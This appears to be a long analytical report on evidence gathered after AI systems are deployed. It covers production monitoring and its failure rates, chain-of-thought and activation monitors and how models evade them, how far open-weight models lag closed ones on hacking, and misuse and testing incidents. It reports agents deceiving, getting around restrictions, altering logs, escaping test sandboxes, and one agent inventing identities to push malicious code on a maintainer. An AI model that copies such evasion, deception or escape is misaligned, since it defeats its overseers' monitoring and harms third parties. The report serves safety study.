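UK AISI argues that safeguards can be useful even if they eventually fail, because they delay misuse. Defenders can use this delay, which UK AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", to fix weaknesses and prepare for attacks. But the delay may be short, because the best open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones. An attacker who can't get past a closed model's safeguards may only have to wait for an open-weight model with similar capabilities.

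Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model if it were easy, and the safeguards deter all but 10 of them. The number of attempts would fall by 99%, but the expected harm would probably fall by less, because the remaining 10 are likely to be the most skilled and determined. If one of them published a working jailbreak, many of the other 990 could use it until the developer fixed the problem. The benefit of the safeguards therefore depends on how quickly the developer notices and fixes a jailbreak. A test that only measures how long it takes to find the first jailbreak doesn't measure this.

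False assurance is most concerning when a developer treats a high refusal rate as proof that nobody can reach a dangerous ability. AISI has broken every system it has tested, which contradicts that claim. A developer may still be able to show that certain attackers would need a certain amount of time, and for a closed model this can justify using safeguards that experts can break. The developer of an open-weight model can't repair a broken safeguard after release, so the decision to release it should depend mainly on what the model can do after attackers retrain it.

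## Evidence gathered while a system is in use

Tests before release usually cover a few thousand runs of tasks that the testers thought of. Once people are using a system, its developer can monitor traffic from millions of ordinary tasks, read samples of conversations and agent logs, and pay outsiders to report weaknesses. This can reveal behaviour that is too rare to appear in laboratory tests or that the testers did not expect. The main difficulty is finding a few dangerous events among a huge number of harmless ones.

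### What real use can reveal

If an agent wrongly deletes a customer's files once in every 100,000 tasks, a test with 10,000 runs has only about a 10% chance of catching the failure, but it will happen about 100 times in ten million real tasks. Real users also do things that no tester would think to try. In a post about analysing real conversations, OpenAI calls failures that appear only in real use "unknown unknowns", and Rao and colleagues made a similar point in their NIST report on monitoring deployed systems.

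Models in real use are also less likely to think they are being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the company's tool for translating a model's internal activity into text found signs of test awareness in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions during programming, although the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and under 1% in real conversations. Some of this gap may exist because ordinary chats differ from programming tasks, but it suggests that behaviour in real use depends much less on a model's guesses about tests.

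Developers can make laboratory tests more realistic by replaying real conversations and simulating deployments. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, these methods measure misbehaviour more accurately. OpenAI ran a test of this kind when it replayed its employees' past tasks with GPT-6 Astra. A replay can't damage anything, because the tools are simulated, but it covers only situations that someone has already recorded.

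### Use inside the company

Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that AI companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. A test at the public launch would have been too late to prevent any harm during those weeks.

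AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) argues that risks now emerge earlier, during AI development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage them. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists insufficient controls on internal use as one of ten gaps in the country's approach to AI safety.

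Internal use can also serve as a test if the company limits what the model can do and watches it closely. thezvi's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* discusses an unreleased OpenAI model that behaved in unwanted ways that earlier evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests based on what it had seen, and then restored access. This worked because the company noticed the problem while it could still be undone. It makes sense to give a new model few permissions at first and add more as evidence accumulates.

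AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks* describes a system that reviewed tens of millions of runs by OpenAI's internal coding agents and flagged problems within 30 minutes. It found every incident that employees had reported, and others they had missed. The most common problems were getting around restrictions, deception and hiding uncertainty, each in less than 1% of traffic. At the time, sabotage and sandbagging had appeared only in artificial tests. A 30-minute delay is short enough for learning from mistakes, but an agent could do a lot of damage before anyone responded.

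A monitor also has to be running to catch anything. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into another company's systems. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current monitor, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

If a monitor sees a share *c* of the traffic and catches a share *s* of the dangerous events it sees, the share it catches overall is

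*c* × *s*

so a monitor that catches 95% of what it sees, but sees only 80% of the traffic, catches 76%. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI put the unmonitored share of its internal coding traffic at less than 0.1%. Outside evaluators later estimated that 75% to 94% of all agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring, as Constantin (2026), in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*, reports. The two figures cover different traffic, but a company needs the broader one to know how much could escape its attention. The true catch rate would be lower still if an agent could choose to work where nobody was watching.

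In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) say that AI monitors are now the main form of oversight for agents used inside AI companies. They want independent evaluators to check whether the monitors cover all internal use, would detect an agent acting against its developer, and can themselves be trusted. The monitors may not be trustworthy because developers often build them from their own models, which might share the faults they are supposed to detect. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that people may struggle to understand and verify a system in which AI oversees AI.

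### Staged release

A staged release, the gradual rollout Shevlane and colleagues envisaged, extends this approach to vetted users outside the company. Bengio and colleagues recommend a similar approach, modelled on clinical trials, for studying effects on mental health.

How much a quiet first stage proves depends on the amount of use and on how well the developer is watching. If users complete *n* independent tasks without a detected failure, and the developer would detect a share *s* of failures, then

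95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / (*n* × *s*)

Suppose 1,000 users each complete 100 tasks and the developer would notice half of all failures. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 6 in 100,000. If the public gives the model ten million tasks a day, there could be up to 600 failures a day without contradicting the results of the first stage. The developer would learn much more by gradually increasing the number of users than by going straight from 1,000 to everyone.

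The first users are also unusual. If a developer vets them for trustworthiness, it will see accidents and unexpected agent behaviour but very little deliberate misuse, so their use of the model can't show how well its safeguards work against criminals.

### Why most alerts are false

After a public release, a developer has too much traffic for people to read, so it relies on automated monitors. Even a very accurate monitor will produce mostly false alerts if dangerous conversations are rare enough.

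Suppose that people have one billion conversations with a model and 1,000 of them are truly dangerous. The monitor catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

true alerts = 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

false alerts = 999,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000

Only about one alert in 1,050 is true. If each takes a person five minutes to check, the company needs more than 83,000 hours of work to find the 950 dangerous conversations. In general, if a share *d* of conversations is dangerous, and the monitor catches a share *s* of these and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others,

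share of alerts that are true = *sd* / (*sd* + *f*(1 − *d*))

For half of the alerts to be true in this example, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in a million.

The problem is much smaller when the behaviour is common. Suppose an agent gets around restrictions in 0.5% of ten million internal tasks. The same monitor would produce 47,500 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so more than 80% of its alerts would be true. A monitor that works well on everyday misbehaviour inside a company could therefore be almost unusable for finding the few customers who want to build a weapon.

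### What a second stage changes

A developer can have a slower, more careful system check the alerts before any person sees them. Suppose each extra stage keeps 90% of the dangerous conversations it receives and only 1% of the harmless ones.

| Alerts remaining after | Dangerous | Harmless | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor | 950 | About 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Second stage | 855 | About 10,000 | 8% |
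| Third stage | 770 | About 100 | 88% |

With a second stage, people would need about 900 hours to check the remaining alerts. A third stage would cut that to about 72 hours, but the system would miss 230 dangerous conversations instead of 50. If one missed conversation could contribute to a catastrophe, the company should probably stop after the second stage and pay for the extra 830 hours of human work.

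Staged review also reduces computing costs. If a full review costs one cent, reviewing all one billion conversations would cost $10 million, but reviewing only the million that the first monitor flagged would cost about $10,000. The first monitor has to check every conversation, so it must be very cheap to run. One option is an activation probe, a small program that looks for patterns in the numbers a model computes while it works. The model computes these numbers anyway, so reading them adds little cost.

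Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each developed a system that starts with a probe and sends suspicious cases to a language model, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026). Anthropic's system checks both the user's request and the model's answer for chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological risks. Google DeepMind's checks only the request and covers hacking. Existing jailbreaks in that area still succeeded more than 1% of the time with every method Google DeepMind tried. Neither system was designed to catch a model misbehaving on its own.

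OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes more stages for the company's internal agents. Activation probes come first, then a model reviews the case, an AI agent investigates it and a further automated investigation follows. People then respond to the cases that remain. An investigating agent can look for context outside a single conversation, such as whether an employee had authorised a strange command.

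The figures in the table assume that later stages clear the first monitor's false alerts as reliably as they clear other harmless cases. But these alerts may be hard for any system to classify correctly. If the second stage wrongly kept 20% of them, about 200,000 false alerts would remain instead of 10,000.

Looking at accounts instead of single conversations can help more than another stage. Suppose the one billion conversations come from 50 million accounts with 20 conversations each, and all 1,000 dangerous ones come from 50 accounts. If the company investigates only accounts with at least three flags, it will almost certainly find all 50. If false flags are independent, only about 56 innocent accounts will reach three. But they are unlikely to be independent, since a virologist's ordinary work might set off the monitor every day. Waiting for three flags also gives an attacker more time.

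### How much monitors miss

A company can count false alerts by checking its alerts, but counting the dangerous events it missed is much harder. In the example, the first monitor misses 50 dangerous conversations among the roughly 999 million it didn't flag. A person reading unflagged conversations at random would have to read about 20 million to find one that was dangerous. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI has acknowledged that it can't yet confidently measure how often its internal monitor misses problems in real traffic.

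OpenAI therefore also tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people try to evade the monitors. Because the testers know which cases are bad, they can calculate what share the monitor catches. That share may not hold for kinds of attack outside the test, which is also a weakness of laboratory tests. For example, a monitor that catches 95% of simulated attacks might catch far fewer of a kind nobody has simulated.

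### Monitors that read reasoning

Many monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, often called its chain of thought. This can reveal a plan before the model carries it out, or show that a harmless-looking action has a harmful purpose. Guan, Wang and colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that this is effective for detecting misbehaviour, but warned that it may be fragile because changes in training or scale could make the reasoning less informative.

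Suppose a developer tries to discourage a model from taking shortcuts, but accidentally penalizes what it writes in its reasoning. The model might learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would see an improvement and miss that the model was hiding more of what it did. A monitor that also checked the model's actions would be more likely to notice.

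*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* predicts that a model's written reasoning will become harder to monitor when getting a reward conflicts with reasoning openly. In one experiment, a model had to keep track of coin flips and lost points for writing too much. It started using abbreviations that no longer showed its reasoning clearly. The advice for developers is to check what each reward encourages a model to write, and to avoid penalising the model for admitting to bad behaviour.

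Avoiding such mistakes may not be enough, because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". GPT-6 Astra can do much more without written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and has more control over what it writes. Lindsey (2026) similarly reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning.

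Agents may also interfere with the record. METR found that agents in the July incident had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale, according to Henry. A monitor is more reliable if it works from a copy of the log that agents can't change.

### Monitors that read internal activity

A model's internal activity may contain information that doesn't appear in its written output. This activity is made up of long lists of numbers, called activations, which people can't interpret directly. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder translates them into text using two modified copies of the model. The first writes an explanation of an activation, and the second tries to reconstruct the original numbers from that explanation alone. Anthropic trains both copies to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, so the first has to include useful information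 in its explanation.

However, the explanation can be false even when the reconstruction is accurate. It sometimes includes made-up details, such as a phrase that never appeared in the conversation. Researchers can catch these by reading the conversation, but they can't check a claim about what the model was thinking in the same way. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

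The tool has already found things that other methods missed. Claude Mythos Preview cheated in one training task, and the translations showed that it was thinking about how to avoid detection. Anthropic also tested the tool on a model that researchers had given a hidden motivation. Auditors identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool, compared with less than 3% without it. The tool clearly helped, but auditors using it still failed in at least 85% of attempts, so they can't certify that a model has no hidden motives.

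Another limitation is the amount of computation the tool needs. It writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it translates. At 300 tokens each, translating one activation for every token of a 1,000-token answer would take 300,000 tokens. In May 2026, Anthropic considered this impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. By 3 December, according to Lindsey, Anthropic was running monitors in production based on tools that translate internal activity into text. But Anthropic doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be its main defence. They seem most useful as an additional check, particularly on models that write little about their reasoning.

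AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring methods are still poorly understood. Publishing how these methods work may also make them less effective. According to the May and June highlights, models can learn to evade monitors and score better on safety benchmarks when their training data describes how developers monitor reasoning or design tests.

### Samples, usage studies and bug bounties

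Monitors find problems that their designers expected. Reading a random sample of conversations can reveal others if they are fairly common. If a problem affects one conversation in 1,000, a sample of 5,000 has a 99% chance of including at least one example. OpenAI has also used models to look for conversations in which users react as if something has gone wrong, even if they don't realise it. This helps find real failures without a list of what to look for. But it won't find most misuse, because someone who gets good help with an attack has no reason to be dissatisfied.

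Usage studies examine what people do with AI more generally. Developers often know little about what their customers use AI for, and these studies can help them find out. For example, if many customers start letting agents make payments, testers can add tests of unauthorised payments. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* lists both a study of how independently agents work in practice and data that outside researchers can use.

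AISI took a different approach by analysing 177,000 tools for AI agents. These tools are software that lets agents do things such as search a database or send a message. AISI presents the study as a way to monitor which tasks agents perform. The method lets researchers learn about agents from many companies without reading anyone's conversations. However, a tool shows only what an agent could do with it, so the study can't identify a particular agent that has used one to cause harm.

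In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders to find weaknesses in a system. Participants may try methods that the company's staff would not have considered, and they can attack the product as customers receive it. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company compared an automated system for finding weaknesses with bounties on its biological weapons filters between April and September 2026. Its goal was for the automated system to match or exceed everything the participants had found together, and it announced in October that it had succeeded. An automated system can repeat the search every time a filter changes. But Anthropic made the comparison itself, and a system that did better overall could still miss an attack that one unusual participant would find.

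### Privacy

Monitoring is more intrusive than laboratory testing because it examines real people's conversations. In the base-rate example, sending every alert to a human reviewer would expose about a million harmless conversations to strangers. A second automated stage would reduce this to about 10,000. Reducing false alerts therefore protects privacy as well as saving work.

OpenAI's monitor for internal coding traffic receives the whole conversation, including the model's reasoning and tool use, but people see only the cases that appear problematic. Employees can reasonably expect more monitoring at work than a member of the public who asks a chatbot about an illness. For research on real conversations, a company can ask for permission, as Anthropic did when it measured test awareness only in chats from users who had allowed it to train on their data. But people who give permission may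 use the model differently from those who don't, and someone planning an attack is especially unlikely to agree.

Deleting logs quickly protects users if someone breaks into the company's systems, but makes an attack discovered months later harder to investigate. A compromise is to keep flagged conversations longer than others, though this works only for attacks that the monitor flagged at the time.

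### Models that nobody monitors

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer receives no logs from it and can't close the user's account. A hosting company may be able to monitor models that run on its servers, but users can avoid that by running the model on their own computer. If a closed model is monitored well, some attackers may just switch to an open-weight one.

Bengio and colleagues recommend studying the wider AI ecosystem, for example by developing ways to trace harmful models and their actions back to their source. Research on agent tools can help because it doesn't depend on a developer's logs, and reports of actual attacks can show where such models have already caused harm. Neither can give warning early enough for a company to stop an agent partway through an attack. The developer of an open-weight model has to monitor it before release, by watching how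 its own staff and a limited group of users use the model on servers the developer controls.

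## Retests and misuse reports after release

A released model can become more dangerous without any change to its parameters. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that in Lyptus Research's hacking tests, GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. If token prices fell by 80%, an attacker could buy ten million tokens for what two million used to cost. The 3.1-hour result would still be accurate for two million tokens, but it would understate what an attacker could do for the same money.

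New software has a similar effect. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says attackers are using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs originally built for security testing that direct an AI model through an attack. They combine these with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Testing a model alone, or with the tester's own scaffold, may not show what it can do with one of these frameworks. Attackers can also retrain open-weight models for harm.

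### When to test again

A change in any of the conditions that a test assumed is a good reason to repeat it.

| What has changed | What to run again |
|---|---|
| Someone publishes a better scaffold or attack framework | Tasks the model used to fail, with the new software |
| Computing becomes much cheaper | The same tasks with a larger budget |
| The developer updates the model or gives it new tools | Tests of both ability and safeguards |
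| Someone publishes a retrained version of an open-weight model | Ability tests on that version |
| An incident reveals a use that no test covered | A new test based on the incident |

Testers can't repeat every test each time. It makes sense to start with models that scored just below a capability threshold, since a small improvement could take them over it. Retesting on a fixed schedule is also useful because testers may not hear about a new attack method. AISI has released a tool called optstop that can reduce the amount of testing by stopping where results are already precise or stable enough and continuing where they are uncertain.

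### Testing open-weight models

Anyone can test an open-weight model, even after its developer stops supporting it. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models with closed ones. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

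The open-weight models did worse on longer attacks. On the simulated network The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for hacking. AISI's overall estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag therefore describes GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two, and not V4-Pro, which was further behind on this network.

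V4-Pro was far cheaper to run, however. A run of 100 million tokens on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. V4-Pro's safeguards were also little obstacle, because it refused tasks only occasionally and AISI could try again when it did. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it thinks its results slightly understate what they can do.

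The US testing centre CAISI joined UK AISI for the next assessment, which covered Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Moonshot released the model through its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the parameters by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, when Moonshot could still have decided not to publish them.

One test used 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Models had to develop an attack on each flaw and got credit for intermediate steps. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, which the strongest models achieved on an average of 20 flaws. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models, but it completed all 32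 in one of ten runs. Its safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. The model succeeded in one of ten runs, which is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to 45%, so the test showed that it could do this but not how reliably.

### How to calculate the lag

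*How far behind are open models?* applies a simple method to 17 benchmarks. For each of a series of scores,

lag = date an open-weight model first reached the score − date a closed model first reached it

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek R1, which beat several of o1-preview's scores, came out 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025.

The answer can change a lot depending on which score testers choose. The table applies three standards to Kimi K3's results on The Last Ones.

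| Standard | Closed model that met it | Kimi K3's lag |
|---|---|---|
| An average of 16 steps | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About five months |
| At least one completed run in ten | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About three months |
| At least six completed runs in ten | A newer Mythos Preview, May 2026 | Kimi K3 had not caught up |

As the third row shows, nobody can calculate a lag until an open-weight model has caught up, so published estimates describe leads that closed models have already lost. They don't directly show how long the current lead will last.

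Estimates also vary with the tests. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a general index of ability, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of it for hacking.

| Source | Type of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Private hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Timed hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| Barry | Hacking index, for GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
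| Epoch AI | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks in many subjects | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks in many subjects | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows may differ because developers of open-weight models trained on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, which would make the longer lag more realistic. Testers also run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and some of these companies may run the models badly. That would make the longer lag an overestimate.

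### How much time a precaution buys

AISI regards the lag as preparation time for defenders. If the lag is *L* months and the closed model came out *t* months ago, the time left is roughly

*L* − *t*

AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would have ended between August and November. AISI warned in July that it could not use its estimate to predict whether open-weight models would repeat Mythos Preview's large jump.

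AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its parameters in November, so the lag was about four months until release and five until the parameters were public. The November date matters more for misuse, because Moonshot could have cut off an attacker's access before then.

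A safeguard on a closed model is therefore likely to keep a hacking ability from the public for only about half a year. After that, it can no longer do so, though it may still be useful because the closed model may be easier to use. Developers can give defenders more time by letting them use a model before its general release.

A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean that open-weight models are closer in ability. If the length of hacking task that the best models can complete doubles every *d* months, a lag of *L* months means that closed models can complete tasks longer by a factor of

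2^(*L*/*d*)

AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It then estimated a doubling time of eight months, which implies that abilities differed by a factor of 1.7 to 2.4. With the 2026 lag of four to seven months and AISI's later estimate of 4.7 months for the doubling time, the factor is 1.8 to 2.8. By this rough calculation, defenders have less time to prepare, even though the difference in ability has stayed about the same or grown.

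These figures apply only to hacking. Bengio and colleagues put the lag at three to twelve months, depending on the ability. Six months may be enough to fix many software flaws, but probably not to improve the screening of DNA orders worldwide.

### A largely automated attack campaign

Retests measure what a model could do for an attacker, and misuse reports can show what attackers have done with one. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

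The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate, and relied mostly on standard open-source tools. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and exploring the network. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. People also decided when to use stolen passwords and which data to take.

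Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the volume, speed and pattern of requests, which at times reached several operations per second. Anthropic had records of the model's activity, so this is unusually direct evidence that an agent carried out most of an attack on real targets.

But the share of the work that AI did doesn't measure how much it helped the attackers. A well-funded state group might have broken into the same organisations without AI, using more people or taking longer. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. For instance, it claimed to have passwords that didn't work. People had to check its results, which slowed the attackers down. Anthropic suggests that less experienced groups could now run attacks on this scale. The case is weak evidence for that, because this group had the skill to build its own attack software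 and the money to run it.

### More attacks with familiar methods

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin said organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving agentic frameworks. The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly used to attack the European Commission in October.

The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get. In its view, AI makes attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. An agent can search everything an organisation has connected to the internet and find a forgotten password or key within minutes. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the NCSC had seen. The NCSC's account is fairly strong evidence about how attackers use AI, since it draws on many incidents and identifies the software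 involved. It doesn't show how much damage AI added, because the NCSC reported a "marked rise" without giving a figure.

### Harms that nobody tested for

Testers sometimes miss a harm because they never measured it. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, agreed with users far too readily. The update had done well in OpenAI's usual tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for excessive agreement. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

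To prevent this, the testers needed to measure a different behaviour and take the experts' unease more seriously when the scores looked good. More elicitation would not have prevented it. A test for excessive agreement also needs to vary how the user's message is phrased, because AISI has found that phrasing affects how much a model agrees.

OpenAI could correct its mistake quickly because the problem appeared in ordinary conversations and users complained. Harm that develops over weeks of use is harder to notice. Dai and colleagues (2026) studied Reddit posts and found signs that people were becoming dependent on AI months before the press covered the problem. Tests that use single conversations can't show whether someone will come to rely on a model over several months.

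Public posts can therefore serve as an early warning. They can't show how common dependence is, since people who post about their use of AI may differ from those who don't. But a developer can use them to decide what to measure next, for example in a long trial with volunteers.

### What incident reports leave out

Researchers can't calculate how often AI-assisted attacks succeed without knowing how many were attempted, including those that failed unnoticed. Incident reports usually don't give that total. Anthropic's account gives partial information, the approximate number of targets, but it covers a single group, and Anthropic can see only the use of its own models.

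A change in the number of reports also combines several changes:

reports = attacks × share noticed × share reported

If attacks doubled, and organisations also became twice as likely to notice an attack and twice as likely to report it, the number of reports would rise eightfold. Researchers who had only the number of reports couldn't distinguish this from an eightfold rise in attacks alone. Publicity about AI-assisted hacking could make organisations more likely to notice and report attacks by leading them to check their systems more carefully.

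Publicly known incidents are also unrepresentative. A company may keep quiet about a breach to protect its reputation, and an AI developer chooses which cases of misuse to publish. The NCSC says current agentic frameworks are "noisy", which makes them easy to detect. Attackers who use AI more stealthily would appear less often in its reports, so the known cases may make AI attacks seem clumsier than they are.

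The cause of an incident can be uncertain even when investigators know what happened. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) discusses "Black October", a wave of serious software flaws disclosed in October, and a major theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Lambert sees the disclosures as a sign that AI's cyber risks had begun to materialise, but considers cryptocurrency a poor industry for spotting new harm from AI because it has a long history of hacks.

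Bengio and colleagues call for shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI. Such reports would be most useful to testers if they included the model, the attack software and the steps people had done themselves. Testers could then repeat the attack in a simulated network, with and without the model, to estimate how much the model had helped.

### Whether events have matched the tests

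The attacks of autumn 2026 broadly resemble what models had done in tests. In The Last Ones, models broke into a network with planted weaknesses, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The NCSC has since described real agents that exploit well-known weaknesses and make a lot of noise. A closed model first completed the test network in April and the open-weight Kimi K3 did so in July, before the rise in attacks that the NCSC dates to September. This doesn't prove that open-weight models caused the rise, since attackers also used new frameworks and resold access to closed models.

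The 2025 campaign suggests that tests of independent hacking can understate the danger, because a model that fails them may still be very useful to a skilled team. The campaign took place about seven months before any model completed The Last Ones alone. The attackers didn't need an agent that could do everything, because they could approve important steps, check its claims and try about 30 targets.

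Evidence that models can find new flaws has also held up, although the effects appeared first in defence. Bengio and colleagues report that new models abruptly increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. In early November, the NCSC's chief executive said that more than a thousand flaws had been fixed in a month in Linux, a widely used operating system. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The rise in attacks that the NCSC reported three weeks later is compatible with this, because those attacks used old weaknesses.

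None of these cases tests the predictions about biology. Bengio and colleagues say misuse has grown especially in cyberattacks and sexual abuse material, and the biological evidence they cite comes from benchmarks. A lack of known biological attacks would be only slightly reassuring, because few people attempt them and a model could raise the risk substantially for years before anyone succeeded.

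## Harm caused by the tests themselves

In 2026, AISI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed or confirmed that models had attacked real people or companies during testing. Some testers had given the model internet access on purpose, and others had left a connection open by mistake. OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment. Anthropic at first mainly blamed its test setup, but later concluded that its models' behaviour was also at fault.

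### AISI's incident of July 2026

AISI ran seven models 122 times in total to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. Both choices were standard in its cyber tests. The agents' virtual machines were isolated from AISI's other systems but not from the rest of the internet.

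Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent using Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

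The agent also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One agent left public notes offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. AISI had no system for watching the test itself as it ran. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and found the malicious code. Within an hour, they had ended every run and isolated the machines. By then the activity had been going on for up to three days.

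AISI found no resulting real-world harm. A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. But in several cases only people's vigilance stopped the agents, and AISI said harm was narrowly avoided.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
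| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. If the runs were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, but they weren't fully independent, since some agents used what earlier ones had left behind. The other five models had no misbehavior in their runs, but that is also weak evidence about any one of them, because each had only about nine runs. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would have a 12% chance of nine clean runs.

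### Deliberate access, misconfiguration and escape

AISI's incident began four days after OpenAI disclosed a different kind of failure. Several OpenAI models had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment and enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the disclosure led the company to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents.

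In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

A misconfiguration during testing by the security company Irregular let a Meta model reach the internet and exploit a flaw in an outside service, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that Google's models also entered real companies' systems during tests.

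| Tester and model | Route to the internet | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, Claude Mythos 5 | Deliberate access | Tried to get malicious code into an open-source project by deceiving a maintainer |
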